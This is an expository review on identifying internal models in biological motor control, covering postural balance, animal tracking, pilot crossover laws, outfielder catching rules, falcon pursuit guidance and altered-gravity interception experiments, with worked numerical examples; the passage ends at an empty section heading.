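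In *Identification of the Unstable Human Postural Control System*, Hwang, Agada and colleagues (2016) applied two mechanical and two sensory perturbations at once while people stood on a normal or a shortened surface. People tend to balance from the ankles or from the hips depending on the surface, and the researchers wanted to know whether such changes come from the body or from its neural control. Because they were studying movement at two joints, one perturbation of each kind would not have been enough.

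Lee, Zhang and Hogan (2021), in *Identifying human postural dynamics and control from unperturbed balance*, propose a mathematical method that needs no perturbations. Any such method has to replace the perturbation with an assumption. If the analyst above estimates from the body's mass and height that the plant is 2, the three recorded numbers give a controller of exactly 3. If the analyst assumes the plant is 1, the same numbers give 1.83, and the analyst can't detect the mistake from the fit.

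### Following a flower or a refuge

Animals that track a moving object can be easier to study, because the object is itself a probe. A hawkmoth hovers while it feeds, and follows the flower if the flower sways. If it follows a fraction H of the flower's movement, then H = PC/(1 + PC), and so

PC = H/(1 − H).

A moth that follows 6/7 of the movement has PC = 6. In 2014, Roth, Sponberg and Cowan developed this idea into a way of comparing experiments on free and restrained animals. The Sponberg Group's *Control theoretic approaches to experiment and analysis of locomotion* (2015) explains that free tracking predicts how hard a tethered moth should try to turn when its turning no longer affects what it sees. The size of any error in this prediction can reveal nonlinearity. *Feedback Control as a Framework for Understanding Tradeoffs in Biology* (2014) presents the method as a way to relate an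 animal's parts to the performance of the whole animal.

When the animal tracks well, a small change in H produces a large change in the calculated value of PC. If H is 0.84, PC is 5.25, and if H is 0.88, PC is 7.3. The calculation also gives only the product of P and C. To separate them, researchers usually record from muscles, but this requires them to know how several muscles combine.

*Variability in locomotor dynamics reveals the critical role of feedback* studies an electric fish that hovers inside a refuge, swimming forwards and backwards to stay there. Two waves run along its ribbon fin from opposite ends, and a camera can record where they meet, which gives an estimate of the controller's output without muscle recordings. The researchers fitted a plant and a controller to each fish and found that both varied a good deal. They then simulated "brain transplants" by giving one fish's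 controller to another's body, and the simulated fish tracked the refuge nearly as well as before.

If the body's gain P is 2 and the controller's gain C is 3, a fish follows 86% of the refuge's movement. If the body responded 50% more strongly and the controller stayed the same, the fish would follow 90%. A fish with strong feedback has little need for a controller closely matched to its body, so good tracking is weak evidence that it has an accurate model of that body.

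*The critical role of locomotion mechanics in decoding sensory systems* (2007) emphasises that inferring the controller correctly also depends on getting the mechanics right. If force mainly accelerates the fish, P is inversely proportional to the square of frequency. An analyst who assumed instead that force sets the fish's speed would make P inversely proportional to frequency, and would infer a nervous system that responds less to rapid changes than it really does.

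Some behaviour is too unstable to measure directly. When two electric fish signal at similar frequencies, each shifts its frequency away from the other's until the fish is far from the conditions researchers want to study. In *Closed-loop stabilization of the Jamming Avoidance Response*, the experimenters added a second feedback loop around the fish to stabilise its frequency, which allowed them to identify the response.

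### When behaviour mirrors the environment

The psychologist William Powers drew a more worrying conclusion from the same equations. Ignore motor noise, and the response to a disturbance is

u = −Cd/(1 + PC).

When PC is large, this is very nearly −d/P, which does not depend on C. With P = 2 and C = 15, u is −0.484 times the disturbance, and doubling C changes that factor only to −0.492. An experimenter who varies the disturbance and records the response will find a clear and repeatable law, but it describes the plant rather than the controller.

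Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, calls this a behavioural illusion. His example is a bird with eyes fixed in its head, which turns its head to follow a bug. The angle of the head matches the angle of the bug precisely. This match only reflects the geometry of looking at something, but an observer could mistake it for evidence of a precisely calibrated link from eye to neck. The link could be crude, nonlinear and different from one day to the next, provided it is strong enough to keep the image centred.

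He applies the argument to rats that press a lever for food. If a rat keeps its supply at two pellets a minute and each pellet takes ten presses, it presses 20 times a minute. If each pellet takes 20 presses, it presses 40 times a minute. If each pellet takes ten presses but the rat also gets one free pellet a minute, it presses only 10 times a minute. The number of presses required and the free food explain these changes, and the only fact about the rat that the explanation needs is that it defends a supply of two pellets a minute.

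Powers also measured practised human subjects, who used a stick to hold a bar of light steady on a screen while a computer pushed it about at random, slowly enough for them to keep up. The loop gain, −PC in our notation, was typically at least 30 in size, so the subjects' movements were within about 3% of the ideal mirror image of the disturbance.

This is a serious warning for anyone who looks for inverse models in behaviour, because a strong feedback controller produces the inverse of the plant even if it has no model. But Powers restricts his analysis of this illusion to changes slow enough for the loop to settle. During a sudden disturbance, the gain is lower and the controller has more effect on what the experimenter sees. Even for slow changes, the command u and the remaining error y are still related by u = −Cy, so an experimenter can recover C, though this requires measuring a very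 small y accurately.

### What pilots adjust

Engineers studying pilots found that the controller itself can come to resemble the inverse of the plant. In their basic task, a person watches an error on a display and moves a stick to keep it at zero while an outside signal keeps disturbing it. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, describe what happened when the stick controlled different things:

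| What the stick set | What the person's output resembled | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The accumulated total of the error | 0.18 s |
| Speed | The error itself | 0.14 s |
| Acceleration | The error's rate of change | 0.43 s |

(The first row comes from a relatively untrained person who was not a pilot. Matching the error to the output by eye is a regression inside a loop, but it does little harm if the person's own noise is small beside the outside signal.)

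The person's behaviour differs in every row, but the combination of person and plant is much the same. Write s for taking a rate of change, so that 1/s means accumulating a total. The plants are then K, K/s and K/s², and the people behave roughly like 1/s, a constant, and s. In each case the product is

PC ≈ ω_c e^(−τs)/s,

where τ is the delay and ω_c is the crossover frequency, at which the loop gain falls to one. This is the crossover law. McRuer, Graham and colleagues (1965) had tested and extended an earlier form of this pilot model in a long series of experiments. The law applies around the crossover frequency and says much less about very slow or very fast changes.

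Solving for the controller gives about ω_c/(sP), with a delay. The person has adapted to the plant, and an engineer could recover the type of plant from the person's controller. This is an implicit model, in the sense used earlier. It may be no more than that, because a person could find the right mixture of error, accumulated error and rate of change by adjusting each until the display stayed steady.

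A delay would also push any competent controller towards the same law. A loop of the form 1/s lags by 90° at every frequency, so the delay can add another 90° before corrections start to increase the error. A delay of 0.14 seconds adds that much at 1.8 Hz, and one of 0.43 seconds does so at about 0.6 Hz. A loop of the form 1/s² already lags by 180° without any delay. The crossover law is therefore useful for predicting how a trained pilot will handle a new aircraft, but it is poor evidence of how the pilot's brain does it.

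### One filter, several mechanisms

Even if an experimenter uses the right probes and measures C perfectly, it may be impossible to tell whether C contains a predictor.

Take a hand whose distance from a target changes by u at each step, so that next x = x + u. One controller keeps an estimate of x. It predicts the next position by adding its own command to the estimate, then corrects the prediction by 0.3 times the latest error:

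next estimate = estimate + u + 0.3(y − estimate).

Engineers call this arrangement an observer, and it contains a forward model. The command is u = −0.5 × estimate. Substituting this into the line above removes the estimate altogether and leaves

next u = 0.2u − 0.15y.

A circuit that takes a fifth of its last command and subtracts 0.15 times its observation would do exactly the same thing without estimating anything. The same algebra merges a Smith predictor into a single formula, and this case is small enough to check by hand.

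The formula does not determine what the forward model predicts, if there is one. For example, an observer could wrongly predict that the hand's distance from the target will grow by 10% a step on its own, correct that prediction by 0.22 of the error, and command −0.68 times its estimate. This observer reduces to the same filter, apart from rounding. Someone who has measured C perfectly could therefore conclude that the animal has a correct model, a mistaken one or none.

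### Balancing a pole in the dark

The alternatives produce different movements if the experimenter removes the visual input. Suppose the hand is one unit from the target and the estimate is correct when vision is cut off. A controller with an observer can drop the correction and continue from its own predictions. Its commands are −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and so on, which add up to −1 and bring the hand to the target. If the plain filter treats the missing input as a reading of zero, its commands are −0.5, −0.1, −0.02 and so on, and the hand stops 0.375 short. If it keeps using the last reading, it continues to push and the hand overshoots the target.

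Mehta and Schaal (2002), in *Forward models in visuomotor control*, used this kind of test on people balancing a pole on a cart. A pole is a good choice because errors grow quickly. If nobody corrects it, a metre-long pole with its mass at the top that starts at rest with a slight lean will lean nearly three times as far after 550 milliseconds. The experimenters blanked the display for up to 550 milliseconds, and people's actions during the gap were indistinguishable from those with full vision.

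Mehta and Schaal compared these results with several candidate controllers. Some contained predictors, one used a stored record of recent signals, and one made no allowance for delay. They ruled out most of the candidates and concluded that people have a forward model in the early processing of sensory signals. On this account, the model estimates the present state of the pole, and an ordinary controller acts on that estimate.

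The experiment is better evidence for prediction than any fit to normal balancing. McRuer and Krendel's operator stabilised one unstable plant with something close to a delayed copy of the error, so instability alone does not require a forward model. But the experiment excludes only the candidates on the list. In the one-dimensional example, a filter that also halved the command at each step while the screen was blank would match the observer perfectly. A pole and cart have four quantities to track (two positions and two speeds), so a rule of this kind would have to be much more elaborate, and varying the pole after people had learned the rule would test it further. Mehta and Schaal also discuss pitfalls in the search for forward models.

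### Choosing the plant

A brain–computer interface removes one of the unknowns, because the experimenter builds the plant. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, recorded from the motor cortex of two monkeys and used the activity to move a cursor according to

new cursor state = A × old state + B × neural activity + b.

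Controlling the cursor differed from controlling an arm in three ways: the experimenters chose A, B and b, they recorded all the neural activity that drove the cursor, and the monkeys could follow the cursor only by sight.

The first test was whether the monkeys predicted the cursor's position. Visual information took about 100 milliseconds to affect the recorded activity in one monkey and 133 in the other. Yet their commands pointed best at the target when drawn from close to the cursor's current position, which the monkeys could not yet have seen. If the monkeys had aimed from where they last saw the cursor, their commands should have pointed best when drawn from that old position.

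Golub and colleagues then tried to recover each monkey's own version of the equation. They assumed that the monkey starts from the last cursor position it has seen, predicts the current position with its own A, B and b, and aims straight from that predicted position to the target. They searched for the values of A, B and b that made the neural activity most consistent with this assumption.

To see how a mistaken model would appear in behaviour, suppose a monkey moves a cursor with two neurons. The first pushes the cursor right and the second pushes it up, but in the monkey's model the second pushes it 30° to the left of up. For a target on the right, the monkey uses the first neuron and hits it. For a target 30° left of up, it uses the second neuron alone, and the cursor goes straight up. It misses this target by 30° every time, which looks like clumsiness to anyone who doesn't know the model.

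The monkeys succeeded on nearly 100% of trials, but their cursors sometimes took roundabout routes. On trials not used for fitting, the recovered models accounted for about 65% of the errors in aim (70% in one monkey and 59% in the other). During a roundabout movement, the neural activity often misdirected the real cursor but would have aimed it correctly if the monkey's model had been accurate. In a simulation where the monkey had a correct model and noisy neurons, the errors were instead larger under the recovered model than under the real one.

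When Golub and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to the cursor's movements alone, it explained almost nothing. The structure was in the activity of many neurons, and most of that activity cancels out before it reaches the cursor. An observer who saw only the cursor could have collected years of data and still attributed the errors to noise.

The 65% figure depends on assuming that the monkeys meant to go straight to the target. The analysis mostly recovers B, the direction in which the monkey treats each neuron as pushing the cursor. One could equally describe this as a stored link from an intended direction to a pattern of activity, which is closer to an inverse model. Golub and colleagues also tried versions in which the monkey aims from the last position it saw, or predicts the present position without using its own recent commands. All of them gave similar errors on new trials.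 The delay test counts against the version in which the monkey aims from the last position it saw. But the monkeys could have passed that test by extrapolating the cursor's visible motion, so it doesn't show that they used a forward model, which has to use the commands.

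## Catching a ball by optical rules

Golub and colleagues could record the neurons that moved the cursor, but researchers who study outfielders usually have only the ball's flight and the fielder's path. They have had to use this evidence to argue about whether fielders predict. The argument goes back to geometry that Seville Chapman published in the *American Journal of Physics* in 1968.

### Chapman's rule

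Suppose a batter hits a ball straight towards a fielder who happens to be standing where it will come down. Measure heights from the fielder's eye, assume that the ball also starts at that height, and ignore the air. If the ball flies for a time T with horizontal speed v, then at time t its height is ½gt(T − t) and its horizontal distance from the fielder is v(T − t). The tangent of its elevation angle α is the height divided by the distance:

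tan α = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt/(2v).

The factor T − t cancels, so the tangent grows at a constant rate. Stronger gravity would make it grow faster, but just as steadily. For a fielder standing anywhere else, the factor doesn't cancel. With g = 9.8 m/s², v = 10 m/s and T = 4 s, the tangents are:

| Where the ball lands | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m in front of the fielder | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
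| At the fielder's eye | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.47 |
| 5 m behind the fielder | 0.59 | 1.31 | 2.94 |

*Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* explains the rule with an imaginary screen between the fielder and the ball. If the screen is a metre from the eye, the ball's image climbs 49 cm every second in the middle row of the table. In the top row the climb slows, and in the bottom row it speeds up. The fielder can therefore keep the climb steady by running in when it slows and back when it speeds up. Movement scientists call this optical acceleration cancellation.

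The rule brings the fielder to the ball because the fielder's horizontal distance from the ball equals the ball's height divided by tan α. If the tangent has risen steadily, it is still positive when the height reaches zero, so the distance must reach zero too. The fielder therefore reaches the ball as it lands, without ever computing a landing point.

This argument doesn't depend on the ball following a parabola, because the rule still works when air affects the ball's flight, if the fielder can run fast enough. Chapman assumed a parabola because he thought drag and spin hardly mattered, which *Paradoxical popups* (2008) describes as a mistake. According to Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015), fielders follow the rule even for pop-ups, whose flight can be far from parabolic. The rule may not give the shortest run, however. A fielder already standing where a ball slowed by the air will land generally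 sees some optical acceleration, so following the rule takes them away from the spot and then back to it.

A simpler rule, to run so that the angle of gaze stays constant, would also bring the fielder to the ball, for the same reason. But it can require more running. The fielder in the middle row of the table can stand still under Chapman's rule. If they adopted the simpler rule when the ball was at the top of its flight, they would have to run back five metres, starting at 10 m/s, and then return, arriving at 10 m/s.

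Chapman's rule specifies how a fielder should run, but not whether the ball is within reach. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, conclude that people do not use optical acceleration cancellation to judge this, so fielders must decide whether to try in some other way. Kistemaker, Faber and Beek (2009), in *Catching fly balls*, point out that the studies supporting the rule had ignored the catcher's own acceleration and the delay between seeing and moving.

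### Balls hit to one side

Most balls also travel to the fielder's left or right. In 1995 McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed that fielders run so that the ball's image moves along a straight line, which they called a linear optical trajectory. If β is the horizontal angle between the ball and the place where the batter hit it, as the fielder sees them, the rule is to keep

tan α / tan β = constant.

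This rule is attractive because one relation controls both directions of running. It doesn't help with a ball hit straight at the fielder, because the ball's image then moves only up and down, so its path is straight whatever the fielder does. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* treats the choice between this rule and Chapman's as depending on where the fielder is relative to the ball, and emphasises that neither rule requires predicting the ball's future position.

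Generalised optical acceleration cancellation, which McLeod, Reed and Dienes described in 2006, keeps Chapman's rule for the elevation angle and adds a rule for sideways movement. The fielder keeps the ball on a constant bearing, meaning that the compass direction from fielder to ball does not change. If the bearing stays constant while the gap closes, fielder and ball must meet. A fielder who sees the ball drifting ahead therefore speeds up.

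The linear rule ties the vertical and sideways movements of the image together, whereas the generalised rule controls them separately. An experimenter can therefore test the two rules against each other by changing only the ball's vertical motion and watching whether the fielder's sideways run changes.

### Virtual balls that leave the parabola

Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) studied catching with simulated balls in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*. Their subjects wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a room 40 feet square (*How to Catch a Fly Ball*, Brown Alumni Magazine, 2010), while the researchers recorded the positions of the head and the glove. The computer altered the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight in ways that would be impossible for a real ball.

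An invented example shows how such a flight can distinguish between the theories. The four-second ball rises normally to its peak of 19.6 metres, then sinks at a steady 9.8 m/s, landing at the same place and time as it would in normal flight. For someone standing at the landing point, the tangent stays at 0.98 after the peak instead of climbing to 1.47. A fielder there who followed Chapman's rule perfectly would run in about three metres and then back out. One who had worked out the landing point while the ball was rising would stay still. If the ball was also moving sideways, a fielder using the linear rule would also have to change their sideways run to keep the stalled image on its line.

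Fink and colleagues report that the results confirmed the predictions of optical acceleration cancellation and conflicted with those of the linear rule and of trajectory prediction. Warren told Brown University (2010) that the finding contradicts the popular view that people have a model of the world and its physical laws in their heads.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. It is strong evidence against a fielder who predicts the landing spot once, early in the flight, and sticks to the answer, but a fielder could also keep revising the prediction. In the invented example, a fielder who knows the strength of gravity, and sees the ball just past its peak already sinking at 9.8 m/s, should expect it to land 7.6 metres short of the true spot. A second later, the same calculation would put the landing spot only 2.7 metres short, so this fielder would also run in and then back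 out. Aguado and López-Moliner propose a predictor that revises its answer in this way, and experiments that alter gravity or hide the ball test it more directly.

Some researchers still think good fielders predict the landing point only once. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes a claim by Chodosh and colleagues that players like Willie Mays look at the ball, work out where it will land, run there as fast as they can and wait. Under Chapman's rule, a fielder arrives at the same time as the ball, so one who regularly arrives early is not following the rule throughout the run.

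### Pursuit laws in falcons

A falcon chasing another bird has a similar problem. Biologists had often described its approach with a geometric rule, such as keeping the prey on a constant bearing. Brighton, Thomas and Taylor (2017), in *Terminal attack trajectories of peregrine falcons*, object that such a rule describes "pattern, not process". A constant bearing results from steering well, but it doesn't show what the bird responds to. They looked instead for a guidance law, which relates each turn to what the bird sees.

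In proportional navigation, the law that most guided missiles use,

rate of turning = N × rate at which the direction to the target rotates.

If the direction to the prey rotates at 10° a second and N is 3, the falcon turns at 30° a second. It doesn't need to know the prey's distance or speed. When N is 1, the falcon turns as fast as the direction to the prey does, so the prey stays at the same angle to the falcon's flight path. When N is large, the falcon's turning soon stops that direction from rotating, and the prey stays on a constant bearing. One law can therefore produce several of the patterns that biologists had treated as separate rules.

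Brighton and colleagues fitted captive peregrines with GPS receivers and cameras, and had them attack lures thrown by a falconer or towed by a small drone. For each of 55 attack passes, they simulated the falcon's path under proportional navigation, and its path if it turned in proportion to the angle between its heading and the prey. They counted a simulation as successful if it followed at least the last two seconds of the attack with an average error below 1% of the distance flown. Proportional navigation succeeded on 46 passes and the alternative on 35. The median N was 2.6, compared with 3 to 5 in most missiles. A lower value suits an animal with noisier senses and longer delays, because N also multiplies errors in the perceived rotation.

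Brighton, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Attack behaviour in naive gyrfalcons is modelled by the same guidance law*, found that captive-bred gyrfalcons followed the law on their first flights against robotic targets, though with a lower N than peregrines. This suggests that a bird doesn't need much hunting practice to steer this way.

Even guidance laws are hard to tell apart under some starting conditions. *Hawks steer attacks using a guidance system tuned for close pursuit* points out that a hawk initially flying straight at its prey will follow the same path under proportional navigation with N = 1 as under the alternative law, so only attacks that start in another direction can distinguish the two.

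A law can also fit well when the researcher assumes the wrong target. *Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points* analyses 62 attacks by hawks on swarms of bats. Proportional navigation fitted better than the other laws when the researchers assumed that each hawk steered after the bat it tried to grab. But when they tested this assumption, they found no evidence that the bat's movements affected the hawk's steering. The hawks seem to have aimed at fixed points in the swarm instead.

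### A planner that obeys every rule

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, complicated the debate with a simulated fielder that does predict. Its internal model treats the ball's flight as a parabola disturbed by random noise, and it keeps an estimate of its own position and the ball's, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. It sees best in the direction of its gaze and runs more slowly backwards than forwards. At each step it searches for the sequence of leg and eye movements that minimises a combination of its expected distance from the ball at landing, its uncertainty and the effort of running. It makes the first movement, observes again and makes a new plan.

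They gave this planner a task from an experiment by McLeod and colleagues, in which a ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and a person started about six metres from where it would land. The planner ran along a curved path, as people do. The tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, the bearing stayed within a 5° margin, and the ball's image followed a nearly straight line. The planner matched all the optical rules about as precisely as people had. Yet it neither measures nor represents any of the angles in those rules, as Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) emphasise in *Computational elements of natural vision*.

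A little geometry makes this less mysterious. Imagine a fielder who knows exactly where and when the ball will land, and runs straight there at a constant speed that gets them there just in time. Ball and fielder both have constant horizontal velocities and meet at time T, so the gap between them always points the same way and shrinks as w(T − t), where w is the speed at which it closes. The bearing is therefore constant, and

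tan α = ½gt(T − t) / w(T − t) = gt/(2w),

which again rises at a constant rate. For instance, the fielder who started five metres too far back in the table above could run in at 1.25 m/s. The gap would close at 11.25 m/s, and the tangents would be 0.44, 0.87 and 1.31. This fielder would match Chapman's rule perfectly with their eyes shut. The planner doesn't run at exactly constant speed, but its effort cost rises with the square of the force it applies, which discourages bursts of acceleration.

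The optical rules failed when Belousov and colleagues sent the ball over the planner's head, too far for the planner to reach it in time by running backwards. The planner turned away from the ball, sprinted, and looked back when the ball was closer. The tangent no longer rose steadily and the bearing changed. Good outfielders also turn their backs on long balls, so this is a real gap in the rules, although their supporters never meant the rules to cover such catches.

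Belousov and colleagues also varied the delay and the noise. With long delays and a predictable ball, the planner relied almost entirely on its internal model. When the ball was less predictable, the planner looked back at it more often. They suggest that an outfielder, who has about three seconds to act, can keep responding to the ball, whereas the catcher behind the batter, who has a fraction of a second, may have to predict its path.

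This shows that the optical patterns are compatible with planning, but not that fielders plan. Belousov and colleagues present a computational-level account, which describes the problem a fielder solves and the best solution to it. Evolution or practice could have supplied a simple rule that comes close to that solution. Proportional navigation is an example of such a rule. Under simplified conditions, N = 3 hits a stationary target with the least steering effort, and the peregrines' median was close to 3. Engineers need a mathematical model of the chase to prove that this value is best, but a missile or a falcon can follow the law without one.

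### When each model fits the other's paths

In *If it looks like online control, it is probably model-based control*, Straub and Rothkopf (2024) simulated a person walking at 1.29 m/s to intercept a target that starts three metres away and moves at 0.6 m/s. One controller had no internal model and turned the walker to keep the target's bearing constant. The other used an internal model to plan. When Straub and Rothkopf fitted each controller to the other's average path, both fits were close over a wide range of effort costs for the planner. They conclude that average paths can't show which kind of controller produced them.

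The two walkers did differ once the simulation included delays of 100 or 200 milliseconds and realistic noise in sensing and movement. The planner still intercepted the target on at least three-quarters of trials, while the rule-follower's success rate fell quickly as the noise grew. Straub and Rothkopf argue that people must have some form of internal model, since people intercept targets reliably despite delays and noise.

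Straub and Rothkopf's comparison somewhat favours the planner, which combines its observations over time and has an accurate model of its own delay. The rule-follower acts on each noisy observation as it arrives. A walker who smoothed the last few observations before applying the constant-bearing rule might cope better with noise without predicting anything, though smoothing would add to the delay. Straub and Rothkopf accept that controllers of this general kind could have richer internal states, but they did not simulate one. They also say that their results do not prove that people use a model, and they recommend studying how paths vary from trial to trial, not only the average paths.

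A path that matches an optical rule is good evidence for an as-if model. It supports predictions of how the fielder will run for similar balls, and counts against any mechanism that would have produced a different path, such as sprinting to the landing point and waiting. It is weak evidence that the fielder measures the angles in the rule, and even weaker evidence that the fielder has no model of the ball's flight. Rothkopf and Hayhoe suggest testing people with balls that come from behind and pass over their heads. The optical rules do not specify when to look away from such a ball, while the planner predicts that fielders will alternate between looking at the ball and where they are running, and will look back at the ball more often when its flight is harder to predict.

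## Altered gravity and hidden targets as tests of prediction

A fielder who plans and one who follows an optical rule can run the same path if they watch the ball throughout and it falls normally. To tell them apart, experimenters have changed how the ball falls or stopped people from seeing it.

Changing gravity is a useful test because someone who predicts when the ball will land needs a value for gravity and may use the wrong one, whereas Chapman's rule contains no such value. Hiding the ball removes the information that online control needs.

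### Catching in orbit

In 2001 McIntyre, Zago and colleagues reported that astronauts on the space shuttle caught balls as though the balls were still subject to Earth's gravity. *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target* (Zhao, 2015) describes the experiment. The ball started 1.6 metres above the catcher's hand and moved down at an initial speed of 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 m/s. On Earth, people began rotating the forearm upwards about 200 milliseconds before contact, and biceps activity peaked about 40 milliseconds before contact, whatever the initial speed. In orbit, where the ball did not speed up, the peak came earlier.

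Suppose that a catcher starts to move when the ball seems to be 0.2 seconds away. A catcher who expects it to accelerate at g will start when its distance is

0.2v + ½g(0.2)² = 0.2v + 0.196 metres,

where v is its present speed. In orbit the ball takes 0.2 + 0.196/v seconds to cover that distance, so the catcher starts 0.196/v seconds too early. A simpler catcher might divide the ball's distance by its speed, ignore acceleration, and start when the answer falls to 0.25 seconds. On Earth this rule works very well, giving a start within 3 milliseconds of the right moment at all three speeds. In orbit it gives a start that is 0.05 seconds early at every speed.

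| Speed of the ball in orbit | How early a catcher starts who expects Earth gravity | How early a catcher starts who divides distance by speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s | 0.28 s | 0.05 s |
| 1.7 m/s | 0.12 s | 0.05 s |
| 2.7 m/s | 0.07 s | 0.05 s |

The important evidence is how the timing of the response changes with the ball's speed, because an early response alone could have other causes. For instance, an arm in orbit no longer needs holding up, which might change how the biceps behaves. McIntyre and colleagues found that the shifts in timing matched neither the ball's real motion nor a rule that ignores acceleration, and proposed that the brain uses an internal model of gravity.

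Baurès and colleagues objected to the methods of this and related experiments in 2007. Zhao, who sides with them, argues that a rough visual rule of thumb would fit the results without an internal model of gravity. The objection is strongest for an earlier experiment by Lacquaniti and Maioli, in which people caught a ball they could not see after its release. The ball fell from only three heights, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 metres, which take about 0.29, 0.40 and 0.49 seconds, so people could have learned three waiting times in the first few trials. Their muscles also lacked the consistent anticipatory activity they showed when the ball was visible.

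Zhao also cites a study by Siegler, Bardy and Warren in which people bounced a virtual ball on a racket. When the experimenters changed the simulated gravity, people adjusted at once. They seem to have timed the racket by how long the ball took to rise. Under any constant gravity, a ball that rises for half a second takes another half second to fall back to the same height, so people can use this method without knowing g. But the method doesn't work for a ball that starts out moving down toward the catcher, because there is no rise to time, and the result does not explain the astronauts' errors.

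Zago and colleagues replied in 2008 that their findings were "indicative of a rather unsophisticated model of effects of gravity". They claimed only approximate, implicit knowledge, not a grasp of Newtonian mechanics. Zhao treats this as a retreat. It gives up precision, but a catcher who responds too early because they expect the ball to speed up is still predicting. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Zhao reserves "internal model" for something that mimics a physical process and counts a stored value for gravity as only a calibration.

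### Fly balls that disappear

In *Catching What We Can't See*, Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012) both altered gravity and hid the ball. Twenty-four people watched a baseball scene on a screen, moved a picture of an outfielder left or right with a mouse, and clicked when they thought the ball had reached the outfielder's hand. In some trials the ball suddenly began to move as if gravity had vanished or doubled. Half a second later it disappeared, and stayed hidden for the last 750, 1,000 or 1,250 milliseconds of its flight. In a separate session about a month earlier or later, the same people saw the whole flight.

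Suppose a ball falling at 10 m/s, with no air resistance, disappears 1.25 seconds before it lands. Without gravity, it has 12.5 metres left to fall. Someone who assumes normal gravity will expect the fall to take 0.87 seconds and click almost 0.4 seconds too soon. Under doubled gravity, the ball has about 28 metres left, and the same person will expect the fall to take 1.57 seconds and click about 0.3 seconds too late. They will also misjudge where the ball lands, because it keeps moving sideways as it falls.

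People who did the hidden session first made this kind of error. Those who had already seen the altered flights in full responded in ways that reflected both normal gravity and how the altered balls had moved. When the ball stayed visible, people seemed to combine prediction with visual correction.

A rule that uses only the ball's last visible motion does not easily explain the first group's errors, since people saw half a second of altered motion and still expected normal gravity. The second group's results are more ambiguous, because these people may have learned either new values for gravity or a correction for each kind of flight. The experiment is also better evidence of what people can extrapolate than of how outfielders steer, because participants moved a picture with a mouse instead of running.

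People extrapolate some kinds of acceleration better than others. *Humans Can Track But Fail to Predict Accelerating Objects* describes a test in which a disc moved horizontally across a screen, speeding up or slowing down, and vanished after 200 to 800 milliseconds. People could follow its changing speed with their eyes, but failed to allow for the acceleration when judging where a hidden disc would be. This makes it more likely that the fly-ball errors reflect long experience of falling objects rather than a general ability to extrapolate any motion.

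That experience may cover more than free fall. In La Scaleia, Lacquaniti and Zago's *Neural Extrapolation of Motion for a Ball Rolling Down an Inclined Plane* (2014), people tried to punch a real ball that had rolled down a slope. The ball accelerated at about 3.2 m/s² on the gentlest slope and 5.9 m/s² on the steepest, so someone who always expected 9.8 m/s² would punch too early. People were most accurate when they could see the ball until they hit it. When a stop held the ball at the end of the slope and they had to punch where it would have gone, they still partly reproduced its path, speed and arrival time. But each slope came in a block of 60 trials, so they could have learned how the ball rolled during the experiment.

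### Walking towards a target that vanishes

Experiments in which people walk to a target give much less support to prediction. In *Intercepting a moving target* (2017), Zhao and Warren had ten people in head-mounted displays walk to intercept a green bar that moved sideways at 0.6, 0.8 or 1 m/s. After 2.5 seconds the bar passed behind a simulated screen, which left it clear, blurred it to one of four degrees, or hid it completely. The walker then had to continue for about four more seconds.

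Zhao and Warren predicted how walkers' errors would change under several kinds of control. If walkers steer by current vision, their errors should grow with the blur and be largest when the bar disappears. If they have an accurate and lasting model of the bar's motion, blur should make little difference. If their model is cruder, errors should rise with blur only until relying on the model works better than relying on vision, and then level off. If blurred images keep corrupting an otherwise good model, errors should fall when the bar disappears, because the corruption stops.

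For the two faster targets, errors grew with the blur and then jumped when the target was hidden, leaving walkers up to a metre behind it. Walkers turned more for faster targets both before the target reached the screen and while it was blurred, so they could tell the speeds apart. Once it was hidden, their turning no longer depended on its speed, and they walked nearly straight on. They intercepted the slowest target accurately even when it was hidden, but they had almost finished turning onto the right course before it disappeared.

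Someone predicting the target's path would also walk straight on after finding the right course. The evidence against prediction is that, with the faster targets, people had not finished turning when they lost sight of the target, and did not finish afterwards. The prediction they needed was simple, because the bar moved in a straight line at a constant speed. However, a model that lasts half a second could help compensate for the delay between seeing and moving and still be useless for a four-second gap.

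Zhao's thesis also reports experiments with targets that changed speed. People learned to expect the change and adjusted their heading before it happened. If they could still see the target afterwards, they adjusted again to suit its new speed, but if it was hidden, they turned through a constant angle. This suggests that they had learned a habitual turn and were not simulating the target's motion. They still anticipated the change from memory, which a rule that responds only to the present image could not do.

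### Is a model necessary or sufficient?

Zhao and Warren conclude from these experiments and a wider review that an internal model is neither sufficient nor necessary for people to perform at their normal level. Zhao argues against sufficiency by citing many tasks in which people do worse without vision. Drivers who changed lanes in a simulated dark tunnel usually failed to straighten up in the new lane, even after being shown their errors. People can walk blindfolded to a place they have seen, but their accuracy becomes much more variable beyond about nine metres. Catchers who saw a tennis ball only in 20-millisecond flashes caught well when the gaps between flashes were 40 milliseconds or shorter, but noticeably worse when the gaps were 80 milliseconds.

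In one catching experiment, people also changed their movements to see the ball for longer. When the ball vanished as soon as they began to move their hand, they learned to start later, move faster and open the hand wider. Starting later gave them a longer view, and opening the hand wider allowed for more uncertainty about where the ball was.

An internal model may not be necessary, because rules without one, such as holding the target's bearing constant, can reproduce the paths that people walk. As with fielders, this leaves open whether people use a model.

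The decline without vision also does not rule out a predictor that needs frequent correction. Zhao accepts this, but argues that a model which fades as soon as vision stops makes the same predictions as online control and so cannot be tested. That is a fair criticism of explaining every failed occlusion test by saying that the model faded, but changing gravity provides another test. If people use a stored value for gravity, the change should bend their paths even while they are watching the ball.

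### Running under slightly wrong gravity

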